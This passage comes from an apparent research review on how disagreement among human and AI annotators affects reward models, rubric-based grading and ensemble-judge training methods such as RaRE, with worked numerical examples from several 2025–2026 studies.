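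Consistency is a risky basis for excluding people. In a second dataset, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. That may mean careful people notice more harm, but someone who rates almost everything near 100 will also look consistent, so the filter could simply favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

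### Acting on a predicted spread

A developer can penalise a response for dividing people, for example by scoring it at the mean of its predicted distribution minus k standard deviations. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile of the distribution, which for a normal curve means setting k to about 2.3. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The standard reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A model that predicts a probability for each possible score did so 32.1% of the time when responses were compared by their average score and 13.4% when they were compared by the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

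This penalty favours responses to which nobody strongly objects. It worked in that test because a minority objected that a response was harmful. In the Pell Grant example, it would make matters worse by denying a minority information it badly needs. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Including it has an average value of 1.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But its value at the bottom 1% is −1, so a cautious system would leave it out, as majority vote would.

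Asking the user for clarification favours the user's own preferences. It suits ambiguous requests and questions of length or technical level, but does little to settle a dispute about whether medical advice is safe, because the user may be unable to judge that. Current evaluations can also discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to ambiguous requests, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer who wants the system to ask would have to change how the judge scores clarifying questions.

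Sending a case to a human reviewer favours that reviewer's standard, and current predictions of disagreement would waste much of the reviewer's time. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are disputed and a reviewer can read 200. With an AUROC of 0.615 and normally distributed scores, the reviewer would find about 46 disputed pairs using the model's predictions, compared with 30 by choosing at random. The predicted spread also doesn't show whether people disagree because of a mistake, an ambiguous request or different standards, so someone still has to find out before choosing a remedy.

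### What carries over to steps and concepts

These studies concern whole responses, and crowdworkers provided most of the human judgments. Length, format and taste caused much of the disagreement, but they should matter far less when a mathematician judges whether a step in a proof is valid. Removing conflicting labels is therefore easier to defend when experts disagree about a calculation, which can be checked, than when they disagree about whether a gap in a proof is acceptable.

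The Borda result applies to comparisons, so it doesn't describe a process reward model trained on separate yes-or-no labels for each step, which learns roughly what share of annotators accept a step. The result would be relevant if experts instead compared several possible next steps and the developer trained a Bradley-Terry model on their choices.

The problem with the 60–40 split also applies to steps and concepts, as the soft labels for spiky borders showed. Fang and colleagues' idea of two thresholds could help. Radiologists could say whether a border is at least slightly spiky and whether it is clearly spiky. Their answers would show how widely their judgments vary, but not whether they are all unsure or hold opposing definitions of "spiky".

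Asking a person to review disagreements should work better for steps and concepts than for whole responses, because the reviewer can see what the annotators disagree about. For example, a reviewer who knows that radiologists disagree about the border can go straight to that part of the scan, without first having to work out why the whole response was divisive.

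## Rubric criteria and named qualities as rewards

Two doctors who disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is good might still agree on a single rubric criterion, such as whether the reply tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen. Splitting the judgment into criteria seems to reduce disagreement on those that someone can check against the text. Much of the disagreement remains on criteria that require professional judgment, and some of it shifts to which criteria to include and how to weight them.

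### Smaller questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a language model agreed with experts much more closely when it judged by small, specific questions. Their system, RubricsTree, evaluates AI health assistants that use data from wearable devices. A panel led by a physician arranged more than 100 yes-or-no criteria in a tree, from broad abilities down to individual checks. A language model applied the criteria, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of one physician and five other health experts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an earlier method based on general principles. For advice and action plans, kappa was 0.806, compared with 0.364 for the earlier method.

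These figures measure agreement between a model and people. They suggest that narrow criteria help a model judge as the panel would, but they aren't evidence that the six panel members agreed more with one another. The panel included only one physician, so the study also can't show how often physicians would disagree.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on microbes that may cause cancer. They all gave different answers to 7.7% of the specific multiple-choice questions, but to 19.8% of the questions that asked for a rating on a scale. They disagreed most often on the cumulative score for the evidence that a microbe causes cancer. Part of the gap may come from the question format, as with the dermatologists' asymmetry scales.

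Graders can still disagree on yes-or-no criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two language models apply 931 such criteria to AI-written research reports. The models disagreed on 14–15% of the criteria that asked for lists or depth, and on 27.9% of those that asked for critical analysis. The difference between criteria was larger in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), where two models scored 26 answers to research questions. Their intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.812 on whether an answer connected at least two papers and 0.041 on how well grounded it was.

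### Agreement on 36 criteria

In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of university instructors independently scored 55 drafts of computer science research proposals on a detailed rubric of 36 criteria, most with two or three possible scores. Weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.787, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.198. The last column below gives estimates of the chance agreement implied by each pair of figures. These are approximate because the published figures are averages over several criteria.

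| Group of criteria | Weighted agreement | Alpha | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and structure | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Schedule | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Language and quality | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Approach | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Motivation | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Methodology | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| All 36 criteria | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

On form and structure, nearly every draft received the same score, so the instructors could hardly disagree. Zyska and colleagues consider weighted agreement the better measure for such criteria. If every draft passed, a chance-corrected measure would be undefined, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes for kappa. But this clustering of scores can't explain the result for methodology, where the instructors had more room to disagree and often did.

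Annotators can disagree even when the question is precise. In one course, two instructors scored proposals out of two points on whether they stated a clear research question. Both noticed that one draft did not, but they disagreed about how much to penalise it. One gave it 1 point and the other gave it 0, even though the course had held calibration sessions.

Low agreement on individual criteria doesn't always make the total unreliable. In Exposía, the correlation between two instructors' scores on the same criterion averaged 0.27. If scores on different criteria are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the instructors' totals is also 0.27, however many criteria the rubric has. But if good drafts tend to do slightly better on everything, scores on different criteria are correlated too. Suppose that correlation is 0.1 for any two criteria, whether or not the same instructor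 gave both scores. The correlation between totals over 36 criteria is then (0.27 + 35 × 0.1) / (1 + 35 × 0.1), or 0.84.

Splitting a judgment into criteria can therefore reduce disagreement about the total score while leaving disagreement about the individual criteria. That may be enough for a reward, which uses the total, but an overseer who wants to know whether the methodology is sound will still get an answer that depends on which instructor gave the score.

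### Accepting a criterion and applying it

Experts can agree that a criterion belongs in a rubric but disagree about whether a response meets it. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Other experts reviewed and edited the rubrics, and then an independent expert marked each criterion as valid or not. Agreement on validity was 93.9%.

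Even 93.9% agreement leaves room for dispute. A typical PRBench rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so if objections fell at random, the independent expert would accept every criterion in only about a third of the rubrics. The expert also reviewed only the criteria already in the rubric, so the figure does not reflect any that the expert would have added.

In a separate test, two experts judged whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the criteria for 101 tasks. The kappa between the experts was 0.589, although the rubric writers had instructions to make each criterion objective enough for most readers to agree. The best AI judges agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60. A model that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is useful for grading, but it can't show which expert is right when the two disagree.

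*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison using Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, and a group of 45 more senior physicians judged the same responses from 11 AI models, producing 82,500 pairs of verdicts. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", averaged 0.772 across the models. Since each group marked about half of the criteria as met, this implies a kappa of about 0.54 and disagreement on about 23% of verdicts, close to HealthBench's 22.5%.

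Agreement varied with the model that wrote the response, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Zheng and colleagues found that many low-agreement cases involved plausible responses that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. One physician might accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as emergency advice, while another might require specific warning signs. Training a model to state these details explicitly could reduce this kind of disagreement without changing the rubric.

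The physicians' answers raise doubts about what the rubrics require. Physicians wrote responses to 285 of the cases, and an independent group judged that the responses met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of 30. The physicians may have left out points they considered important to keep their responses short, or they may not have thought the missing points were necessary. The researchers had also removed cases on which AI models met more than half of the criteria, so the remaining rubrics were probably harder for anyone to satisfy.

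The weights can also hide disagreement about how to arrange the criteria. RubricsTree divides the total equally among the branches at each level of the tree instead of using weights from experts. If one of two main branches has two criteria and the other has ten, each criterion in the smaller branch counts for 25% of the total and each in the larger one for 5%. Two experts who agree on every verdict would get different totals if they arranged the criteria differently. A language model also selects which criteria apply to each question, and its selections matched the experts' about 81% of the time.

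### Reward models built from named qualities

A rubric usually needs a judge to apply it to each new response. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, instead build a concept bottleneck reward model, in which the concepts are ten qualities of a response, including correctness, safety, verbosity and readability. The model predicts a score c for each quality from the prompt and response, and a weight w for each quality from the prompt alone:

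reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

The Bradley-Terry model then turns the rewards into predicted preferences.

Suppose a user asks about the dose of a drug, and the reward model weights safety at 2 and readability at 0.5. Response A scores 0.5 higher than response B on safety and 0.6 lower on readability, and they are otherwise equal. The difference in reward is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so the model predicts that 67% of people would prefer A. If an expert thinks B is safer by the same amount, reversing the safety difference lowers this to 21%. Reversing the readability difference instead raises it to 79%, so only the safety dispute changes which response is preferred. An overseer can't see this from an ordinary preference reward model.

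To train the quality scores, an annotator says which of two responses does better on a given quality. Collecting ten such labels for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues request the labels with the highest expected information gain. The calculation uses predictions from several plausible versions of the model:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

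The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The table compares two cases in which the average predicted probability that A is safer is 50%.

| Predictions of two versions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
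| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The method collects labels where the versions contradict each other, because a label helps show which is right. It skips cases where both predict an even split, since the model would learn nothing from another label.

Disputed labels could cause two problems for this method, though the experiments tested neither. Early in training, the versions may contradict each other because the labels came from experts with different standards. The method would then treat the dispute as a gap in the model's knowledge and request another label, which would depend on the expert who supplied it. Later, the model may learn that experts are evenly split, and the requests may stop. This saves money, but the model would then predict almost no difference between the responses on that quality, so safety, for example, could stop affecting the preference in the cases where experts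 disagree about it. Predicting each expert's label separately would avoid both problems, since a new label would then provide information about that expert's standard.

GPT-4o supplied the quality labels in the experiments, so there was no disagreement between annotators. Choosing labels by information gain improved the accuracy of the predicted qualities faster than choosing them at random. Choosing the labels with the most variable predictions made little difference. This strategy resembles using a predicted spread of values to find disputed responses. None of the strategies clearly improved preference prediction, so a developer who monitored only preferences could not tell which models had learned the qualities well.

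### Several judges for one rubric

The choice of judge affects results even when the rubric is fixed. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions with the same rubrics but five different AI judges. Depending on the judge, the trained model scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The researchers then developed Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), which combines two judges and leaves out responses on which they strongly disagree.

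Each judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a rating from 1 to 5. RaRE uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the five possible ratings to calculate an average rating E and a variance V. It then combines the judges:

confidence = 1 / (1 + V)

reward = (sum of confidence × E) / (5 × sum of confidence)

spread = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1)

Here L is the number of points on the scale. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 5, while the other splits its probability equally between 1 and 3. The second judge's average is 2 and its variance is 1, so its confidence is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first judge. The weighted average is (5 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 4, above the plain average of 3.5, and the reward is 0.8. But the spread is (5 − 2) / 4 = 0.75, above the threshold of 0.30 that worked best on medical questions, so RaRE won't use this reward.

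RaRE drops disputed responses by changing their rewards in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each prompt, the model being trained writes eight responses. GRPO calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. RaRE replaces the reward of a disputed response with the average reward of the undisputed ones. This gives the disputed response an advantage of zero, so training does not push the model towards or away from it.

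| Judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | Single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Confidence weighting, with dropping | 0.364 |

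The increase from 0.307 to 0.364 reflects changes in both the method and the judges. With the same pair of judges, dropping disputed responses raised the score by 0.040 or 0.034, depending on the pair. GPT-4o mini also produced these final scores, but RaRE still came first when a model from another company graded the same responses.

Other results cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from dropping disputed responses. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without dropping and 0.330 with a threshold of 0.30, which dropped 5% of responses. A threshold of 0.35 dropped only 2% but lowered the score to 0.273. Dropping so few responses seems unlikely to lower the score that much, so scores may vary between training runs by as much as the reported gain from dropping. In another test, GPT-4o mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped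 to identify disputed responses. Dropping them raised the score only from 0.339 to 0.342. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RaRE's advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

### What dropping would lose with expert judges

The AI judges disagreed mainly because one was more lenient. In four further runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE dropped about a quarter of 25,600 responses. GPT-4o mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped responses higher than DeepSeek had. One of them concerned a child who refused to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the response to say that nobody should override the refusal, but the response said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Because RaRE dropped this response, training neither rewarded nor discouraged a clear violation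 of the rubric.

A constant difference in strictness between experts doesn't have to be a problem, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose a lenient expert rates three responses 5, 4 and 3, and a strict one rates them 3, 2 and 1. Both experts' ratings and the average ratings put the responses in the same order. But each response has a spread of 0.5, so RaRE would drop all three. Subtracting each expert's average for the prompt before measuring the spread would keep them.

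Dropping does the most damage when one expert notices something the others missed. Suppose two doctors give a response a 5 and a third gives it a 1 because it recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. The average score is 3.7. If the other responses to the prompt average 4.5, using that score would make the dangerous response less likely. With dropping, its advantage would be zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could exclude cases where a single judge correctly identifies a safety problem.

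Adding experts would make this worse because the spread depends only on the highest and lowest ratings. Suppose each expert has an independent 10% chance of giving a rating far from the usual one. Two experts would trigger the rule on 18% of responses, and ten experts on about 65%. A larger panel gives a better estimate of expert opinion, yet the rule would discard more of its ratings. The standard deviation of the ratings would depend much less on panel size.

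If experts gave a separate verdict on each criterion, a developer could see where they disagree. If they disagreed about only one criterion, the developer could leave it out for every response to that prompt and still train on the rest. This would preserve more of the experts' judgments, but it would be a poor choice if the disputed criterion concerned safety.

Liu and colleagues also tried to reuse dropped responses later in training, without success. Their method used changes in the model's own probabilities, not new judgments, so the result doesn't show that the dropped responses were useless for training. Experts could not rate all 6,400 responses in a training run that takes about an hour, but they could review some of the several hundred that a 5% rule would drop. If they usually agreed with the stricter judge, the developer should train on that judge's low ratings instead of discarding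 them.
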